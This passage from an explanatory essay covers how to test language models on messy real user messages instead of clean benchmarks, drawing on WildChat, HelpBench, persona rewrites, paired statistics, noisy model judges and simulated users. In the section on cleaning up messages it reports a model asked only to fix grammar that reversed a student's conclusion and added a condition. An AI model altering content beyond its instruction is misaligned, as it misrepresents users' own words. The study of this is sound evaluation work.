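Studies agree less on the direction of change. *Show or Tell?* found that early messages tended to contain only a request, while later ones added more context. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed longer prompts with more formatting instructions in later months. However, they read only 30 pairs of prompts for each type of comparison, chosen to show the contrast by matching the most typical training prompts with the least typical test prompts. In one pair, the early user asks for sentences with the word "impartial",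 and the later one gives detailed instructions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *WildVis*, found a cluster of such requests in WildChat. One popular template could make later prompts look more elaborate even if most people's writing had not changed.

Hicke and Tomlinson report in one passage that the average English sentence in WildChat gets slightly shorter over time, and in another that it gets longer.

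### When real messages are the wrong sample

WildChat is natural text, but its users are unusual. Zhao and colleagues warn that most of them probably work in or around information technology, because the chatbot was on Hugging Face. They also suggest that the anonymity may have attracted users. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) adds that people may write differently when they know others will read their conversations.

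Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Bing Copilot conversations. Programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%, respectively. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

A small share of users can also produce much of a large collection. In a later version of WildChat with nearly 4.7 million conversations, *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that almost 95% of the 2.6 million users had only one conversation. By those figures, the other 5% or so account for nearly half of the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson also found large numbers of templated prompts in the later data, apparently sent by programs using the free service for tasks such as translation.

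A benchmark built from user conversations reflects the mix of users who wrote them. Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 WildChat conversations for WildBench, a benchmark of tasks from real users. A high WildBench score is evidence that a model can handle what WildChat's users wanted in 2023 and early 2024, which may differ from what a bank's customers want today.

To see how much this could matter, take an invented model that gets 90% of simple factual questions right and 70% of everything else. These are its expected scores with the shares of factual questions that Hicke and Tomlinson report:

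| Source of the test questions | Factual questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, start of the six months | 62.4% | 82.5% |
| Copilot, end of the six months | 49.2% | 79.8% |
| WildChat, end of the period studied | 16.6% | 73.3% |

A test based on Copilot's early traffic would overstate the later score by 2.6 points, while one based on WildChat would understate it by 6.5 points. In this example, using another service's messages produces a larger error than using six-month-old messages from the same service. An evaluator with even a small, recent sample of a service's own traffic can check for both problems by comparing the mix of tasks in the sample with the mix in the test.

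## How to test for the gap

An evaluator who has access to a service's own messages can measure the gap in six steps:

1. Collect a random sample of real messages, with the legal right to use them.
2. Label each message for four features: spelling, grammar and register, extraneous content, and information level.
3. Label the benchmark's questions by the same rules and compare how common each feature is.
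4. Build matched pairs that change one feature, then pairs that change several at once.
5. Reverse the test by cleaning up real messages and checking whether the model does better.
6. Run the model on real messages that nobody has altered.

### Collecting messages without exposing people

Whether an evaluator may use people's messages depends on what they agreed to and on the applicable privacy law. WildChat collected conversations from users who had agreed to publication before they started typing. Public posts are easier to get, but the people who wrote them never agreed to be part of a test.

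*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security based on public Reddit posts, such as how to recover a hacked account or whether somebody could track a person through AirPods. The posts came from a web crawl that followed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Following the site's rules doesn't mean that the people who wrote the posts, some of whom were describing stalking or abuse, agreed to this use.

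To protect the people who posted the questions, the researchers rewrote every one. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a first version, which the researchers corrected by hand, removing or changing names, ages and other details where they could. The rewritten questions share hardly any three-word sequences with the originals, so a web search is unlikely to lead back to the original posts.

This protection also removes much of the messiness an evaluator would want to study. Gemini was instructed to write informally but to use "a different writing style, words, and phrasing", and the ten questions printed in the paper contain no obvious misspellings. Gemini also had to add facts that a post left out because they were clear from the forum's name, so "How can I get my account back?" became "How can I get my Discord account back?"

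The selection of posts had a similar effect. The researchers left out posts that vented without asking a clear question, gave too little context for a single reply, or ran over 1,000 characters. Some emotion remains in the questions. In one, a user who has lost several Discord channels to an attack is "scared and really hoping" to restore them.

HelpBench is still a useful test of security advice. The 18 models averaged 82%, but 14% of their responses scored below 65%. Most models that explained how to remove spyware didn't warn that removing it suddenly could provoke a violent partner. But the scores don't measure how well the models would handle the posts as people wrote them. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* also warns that the rewritten questions may differ from people's own phrasing.

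An evaluator could instead keep two versions of the test. The private version would replace names and other identifying details with invented ones of the same kind and keep everything else, including misspellings. The public version would be a full rewrite. The evaluator would run the models on both and publish both scores. The private test would have to run on the evaluator's own machines or under an agreement with the model's provider, since sending a message to another company also discloses it.

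### Labelling and comparing

The labels need written rules, and at least two people should label the same messages with those rules to check how often they agree. Results from WildChat show how much the rules can matter. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label each of 1,000 English conversations as ideal behaviour or as one of six problems, such as missing details, too much information or hostility. It labelled only 22.6% as problems. Yet in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, a model marked more than 75% of short WildChat queries as underspecified. The difference probably comes from different definitions of missing information as well as from the length of the queries.

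One label per conversation also hides overlaps. For example, an angry user who leaves out a date can be labeled angry or vague, but not both, so each message should have a separate label for each feature.

Take an invented rail company that wants to use a model to answer questions about refunds. It labels 500 messages from customers and 500 benchmark questions:

| Feature | Customers' messages | Benchmark |
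|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | 50% | 2% |
| Ungrammatical or casual wording | 70% | 10% |
| Extraneous content | 30% | 5% |
| Deciding fact missing | 25% | 0% |

A single measure of distance such as MAUVE would not show which of these features differ. However, the shares don't show how much harm each feature does. Casual wording, the most common feature in this example, may not affect the answers at all.

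### Making the pairs

A simple program can add misspellings to thousands of questions at a known rate and at almost no cost. The evaluator needs a person or a language model to add personal details convincingly, such as a worry about a sick mother.

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), Truong, Fogliato and colleagues had models rewrite test questions in the style of invented people, or personas. Each persona combined one of 100 short descriptions of a person's job and interests with one of 12 attributes covering age, education, native language, and gender or sexual identity, giving 1,200 possible versions of every question. They tested ten open models on questions about a passage, commonsense questions and programming tasks.

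A model also rewrote every question in standard American English. This serves as a control, because rewriting can lower scores even if the style stays neutral. The effect of a persona's style is the difference in scores between the persona's version of the questions and the standard English version.

Truong and colleagues report that the best and worst quarters of personas differed by 20, 11 and 28 "percentage points" on the three benchmarks, but these seem to be relative differences. In their example from the programming tasks, Qwen3 32B's accuracy falls from 18% to 12%, which is a drop of 6 percentage points, or a relative drop of one third. Sorting personas by their scores and then comparing the extremes also exaggerates the difference, because some personas end up at the top or bottom by luck.

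Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks, so luck is a less likely explanation for their low scores. Nine of the fourteen had the attribute "less than high school-educated". The rewrites for low-scoring personas had simpler sentences and more expressions of doubt.

However, these rewrites are a model's imitation of how people with little schooling write, and Truong and colleagues warn against treating them as examples of how real groups write. They also told the models to avoid grammatical errors, so the experiment tests differences in style but provides little evidence about misspelt or ungrammatical text.

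### Working out the result

Suppose the rail company makes 400 matched pairs by adding misspellings to clean questions, and then runs its model once on each version:

| | Misspelt version right | Misspelt version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean version right** | 264 | 40 |
| **Clean version wrong** | 16 | 80 |

The model gets 304 clean questions right (76%) and 280 misspelt ones (70%). Let *b* be the 40 pairs that are right only when clean, *c* the 16 that are right only when misspelt, and *n* the total of 400. Then:

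- **Net fall:** (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 24 / 400 = 6 percentage points.
- **Flip rate:** (*b* + *c*) / *n* = 56 / 400 = 14%.
- **Standard error of the net fall:** √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(56 − 1.44) / 400 = 0.0185, or 1.85 points.
- **95% confidence interval:** 6 ± 1.96 × 1.85, or about 2.4 to 9.6 points.
- **McNemar's statistic:** (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 576 / 56 = 10.3.

McNemar's statistic uses only the pairs that flip. If misspellings made no difference to accuracy, about 28 of the 56 flips should go in each direction. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from that. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 10.3 or more about 0.1% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that misspellings lower accuracy.

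With only 100 pairs, a 6-point drop could easily be due to chance, as in the law exam example.

Misspellings are 48 percentage points more common in the customers' text than in the benchmark. If they lower the score by 6 points, as the added misspellings did, then by the weighted-score formula the benchmark score is 0.48 × 6 = 2.9 points too high.

The company can then test combinations of features. Suppose misspellings alone lower the score by 6 points, expressions of distress alone lower it by 2, and the two together lower it by 14. The separate effects add up to 8 points, so the other 6 come from the combination, and a test of single features would have missed them.

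### Why one run is not enough

A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so spelling may not have caused some of the 56 flips. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right on 112 of the 400 questions and always gives the same answer to the rest. Two runs on identical text would then differ on about 56 questions, the same 14% flip rate.

Chance flips would go about equally in both directions, so they would rarely produce a split as uneven as 40 to 16. But they can greatly inflate the flip rate without causing a net fall. The company should therefore run the clean questions more than once and subtract the flips between those runs from the total, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with patients' messages.

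More runs also show which questions are affected. A question that the model gets right in five out of five clean runs but only one out of five misspelt runs is worth a closer look, but a difference of three right answers to two is not. Meiklejohn and colleagues ran every HelpBench question five times on each model and averaged the scores.

### Which mistakes became more common

The company also needs to know what the wrong answers were. Suppose every question asks whether a refund is due, and the errors divide as follows:

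| Error | Clean | Misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund that is due | 48 | 84 |
| Promises a refund that is not due | 48 | 36 |
| All errors | 96 | 120 |

Wrong refusals rose by 9 points and wrong promises fell by 3. Customers who misspell words are therefore losing more money than one would expect from a net fall in accuracy of 6 points. If the figures were reversed, the company would bear most of the cost. The company could respond to the same 6-point fall by correcting customers' spelling automatically or by having an employee check every refusal.

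### Checking that a rewrite kept the content

These calculations are valid only if the two versions of each question contain the same facts. Suppose somebody reads the pairs and finds that the misspelt version is missing a fact in 10 of the 40 pairs that the model answered correctly only in the clean version, and in no others. Without those 10 pairs, the net fall is 14 out of 390, or 3.6 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 7.0, which turns a clear result into a borderline one.

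Cleaning up real messages carries the same risk, even with a narrow instruction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars. One of the instructions was to correct surface errors without changing the content. One student had concluded that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the student's judgment by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition for introducing the cars.

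Every model also received an expert's feedback on the essay, which could include advice about claims and evidence, so some changes may have come from the feedback rather than from a failure to edit only the grammar. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that feedback reduced the models' tendency to push all the essays in the same direction. They measured that tendency with embeddings, which can shift when only the style changes, so the printed edit is more direct evidence of changed meaning than the average distances.

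Even when instructed to make only minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. Losing pronouns could matter in a patient's message, where "my" or "her" may show who has the symptom.

A similarity score won't reliably catch such changes, because a sentence and its opposite can share nearly all their words. A better check starts with a list of the facts in the original, including numbers, dates, negations and expressions of doubt. A program can confirm that the numbers and names are still there. A person or a model judge can then check that the original supports every claim in the rewrite and that the rewrite keeps every claim in the original. Both comparisons are necessary because a rewrite can add few unsupported claims and still drop many of the original ones, as with the paraphrased hospital notes.

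Truong and colleagues used a narrower check. They had a model decide whether each rewritten text still contained the information needed for the right answer, and they discarded the text if it didn't. Two models agreed on about 85% of these decisions. The researchers also read 60 of the most extreme cases for each benchmark. This check catches missing information, but not an added claim that points to a wrong answer. Discarding rewrites can leave an easier set of questions, so the researchers adjusted the results for difficulty.

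The rail company's safest option is to have someone who hasn't seen the clean version answer each misspelt question. If that is too expensive, a reader could check all 56 pairs that flipped and a random sample of the other 344. Checking only the flips would reveal faulty pairs that changed the result, but wouldn't show how common faulty pairs are overall.

### Cleaning up real messages

When the company reverses the test, it should correct only one feature at a time. For spelling, an employee could approve each replacement word so that a model can't reword the message. The employee should leave a misspelling alone if the intended word is unclear.

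The company can also use this result to check the artificial errors. If adding misspellings to clean questions lowers the model's score by 6 points, but correcting customers' own misspellings raises it by only 1 point on the messages that contain them, the program's errors were probably too severe or of the wrong kind. The customers' questions could also be easier. To separate these explanations, the company could have the program add errors to the corrected messages.

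Missing facts are harder to fix. If a customer never gave a departure time, the company would have to look it up in its booking records or ask the customer. The completed text would then need its own answer key.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

Evaluators with thousands of written replies often use a language model to judge them, and messy text can affect the judge too. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this with models that judge social bias. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short scenarios, each with a question. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is "Who lacked the stamina?" The judges decided whether each of 3,822 Llama responses supported one of the two people or neither.

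A program then added noise to the responses:

- **Typing errors:** swapped, deleted or neighbouring letters.
- **Informal spelling:** "u" for "you", stretched words, and endings such as "lol".
- **Punctuation:** missing marks and capitals.
- **Colloquial markers:** the informal changes, but with particles such as "lah" or "yaar" in place of "lol".
- **Combined:** informal spelling, typing errors and missing punctuation together.

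Each kind had five intensities from 0.1 to 1.0. For typing errors, this is the probability that the program alters a word. Ryu and colleagues treat 0.3 as closest to real text, because an earlier study found nonstandard spelling in roughly a quarter of the words in text messages. These are the results at 0.3:

| Judge | Flips, punctuation | Flips, typing errors | Flips, informal | Flips, combined | Neutral to biased, typing errors | Biased to neutral, typing errors |
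|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |

Here a flip is any change in the judge's decision, including a switch from one person to the other. The last two columns count responses. The study's headline figure, a 120-fold imbalance, comes from Llama's counts of 240 and 2. That ratio is unstable because its denominator is only 2, so the effect on the reported amount of bias is more informative. Llama classified about 45% of the responses as biased on clean text, and these flips would raise that to about 51%. For GPT-5.4, the rise would be 0.2 percentage points, and the counts in the two directions did not differ significantly.

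The 3,822 responses came from only 42 questions with different names inserted, so they aren't independent. Ryu and colleagues therefore also counted flips by question, using the combined noise. For Llama, changes to "biased" outnumbered changes to "neutral" on 41 questions and equaled them on the other. Any evaluator who makes many pairs from a few templates should also count flips by template.

The paper concludes that combining kinds of noise does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, but its flip rates at 0.3 don't support this. For Llama, the flip rates for the three separate kinds add up to 25.6%, while the rate for the combined noise was 12.3%. The combined rate was below the sum for the other judges too. The combined noise did do more harm than any single kind, but it also altered 47% of the text's tokens, well above the quarter that the paper cites as realistic.

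The study measures changes in judgment rather than mistakes, because nobody checked whether the judges were right about the clean text or whether people would read the noisy versions the same way. The program also misspelt the two people's names, so a judge may sometimes have matched a garbled name to the wrong person.

Ryu and colleagues recommend testing a judge with combined noise at mild intensities before using it and reporting how much its results change. GPT-5.4 and Gemma were much steadier than the two older judges, so choosing a different judge may solve most of the problem.

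The rail company's judge grades replies that are usually free of misspellings, but it probably also reads the customer's question, and misspellings there could affect the grade. When two versions of a question differ only in spelling, the company can show the judge the clean version with both replies, without revealing which reply came from which version. A misspelling can then affect the grade only through the model's reply. This doesn't work when one version leaves out facts, because the judge has to know what the model was told.

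### Simulated users and real participants

Matched pairs of single messages don't show what happens when a conversation continues. Yang and colleagues tested longer exchanges with RUT-Bench, in which an agent uses software tools to do things such as make a booking. They wrote 234 tasks and had a model script an ideal user for each, then rewrite that user's lines in six less helpful ways. These are the average success rates of the five proprietary models they list, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

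| User's behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9% |
| Switches goals | 39.3% |
| Impatient or hostile | 38.1% |
| Gives too much information | 35.9% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% |
| Leaves out details | 23.5% |

Missing details lowered scores by 19.4 points, about four times as much as hostility did. But the user's lines appear to be fixed in advance, so an agent that asks a question can't get an answer. A model checked that agents could work out the missing details from the conversation, yet the description of the rewriting also allows for gaps that an agent would have to ask about. In those cases, as with some of the medical questions, an agent would lose marks for asking. The same problem could arise with contradictory conditions, where it may be right to ask which one matters more.

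A live simulated user can answer questions, but may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 tasks. It combined measures of behaviour, task success and satisfaction ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0.

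The components of that score differ a great deal. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, where people scored 87.4. But when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by an average of 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. A simulator may therefore estimate an agent's success rate adequately even if it is poor at writing realistic messages. Simulators are also unreliable substitutes for a satisfaction survey. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were too high by 18% of the scale.

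The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and on 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In the same study, people in four countries did 18 of the tasks. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were further from the results for the second group. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss this difference.

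That study also found that simulated users made hard tasks look harder than they were. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. Part of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers picked those tasks after the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and some would have gone better in a sixth. The study also had only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

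Most comparisons of simulated and real user messages find clear differences. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated messages are wordier and more readable than real ones, with fewer grammatical errors, and that simulated users are easier to satisfy. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model judge compared 998 real WildChat messages with a model's reconstructions of them. The judge rated the real message as more typical of a user in 63.2% of pairs and the reconstruction in 11.8%.

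*PersonaForge* (2026) is an exception. People who read 64 transcripts could not reliably tell its simulated users from real ones, and were right 51.6% of the time. With so few transcripts, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 64%. The researchers also standardised the formatting, which may have removed some features that an evaluator of messy text would want to keep.

Training a simulator on real messages may help, but the results conflict. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that UserLM, which was trained this way, generally came closer to real behaviour than other simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, UserLM scored 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models in the main table. That test required the simulator to follow detailed instructions about a customer's goal, which a small model trained to imitate chat messages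 may do badly.

Human participants also differ from real users. In both customer-service studies, they followed written instructions and had no money or holiday of their own at stake, so they may be more patient or less careful than a customer whose flight leaves tomorrow.

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added by a program | Very low | High, with a known error rate | Low, and limited to features such as spelling and punctuation |
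| Persona rewriting | Low, plus content checks | Medium, because facts and style can change together | Uncertain, because a model imagines the writer |
| Simulated users | Low to medium | Medium, with a fixed goal but varying conversations | Better for success rates than for writing style |
| Real participants | High | Medium, with a fixed task but free wording | High, though they are playing a role |
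| Unaltered real messages | Medium to high, because experts must write answer keys | Low | Highest |

The rail company could use the cheap methods to find out which features matter and then pay participants to test only those. It should recruit people with different dialects and levels of education, because an average over all customers could hide a group that the model serves badly.

### Testing on unaltered messages

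For the last step, the company needs a sample of messages that it hasn't used to design the pairs. Employees who know the refund rules should write the answer keys before they see any model's reply. If a message leaves out the departure time, the key should accept a reply that asks for it.

The company can then compare the model's accuracy on customers' messages with the accuracy predicted by the benchmark score after adjusting for all four features. If the prediction is 69% but the model gets only 248 of 400 messages right (62%), the 95% interval is about 57 to 67%, so the adjusted score is probably still too high. Employees should read the 152 wrong answers and look for something the labels didn't cover. For example, some customers may have asked about two tickets in one message, or pasted a long exchange with another employee and written only "see below".
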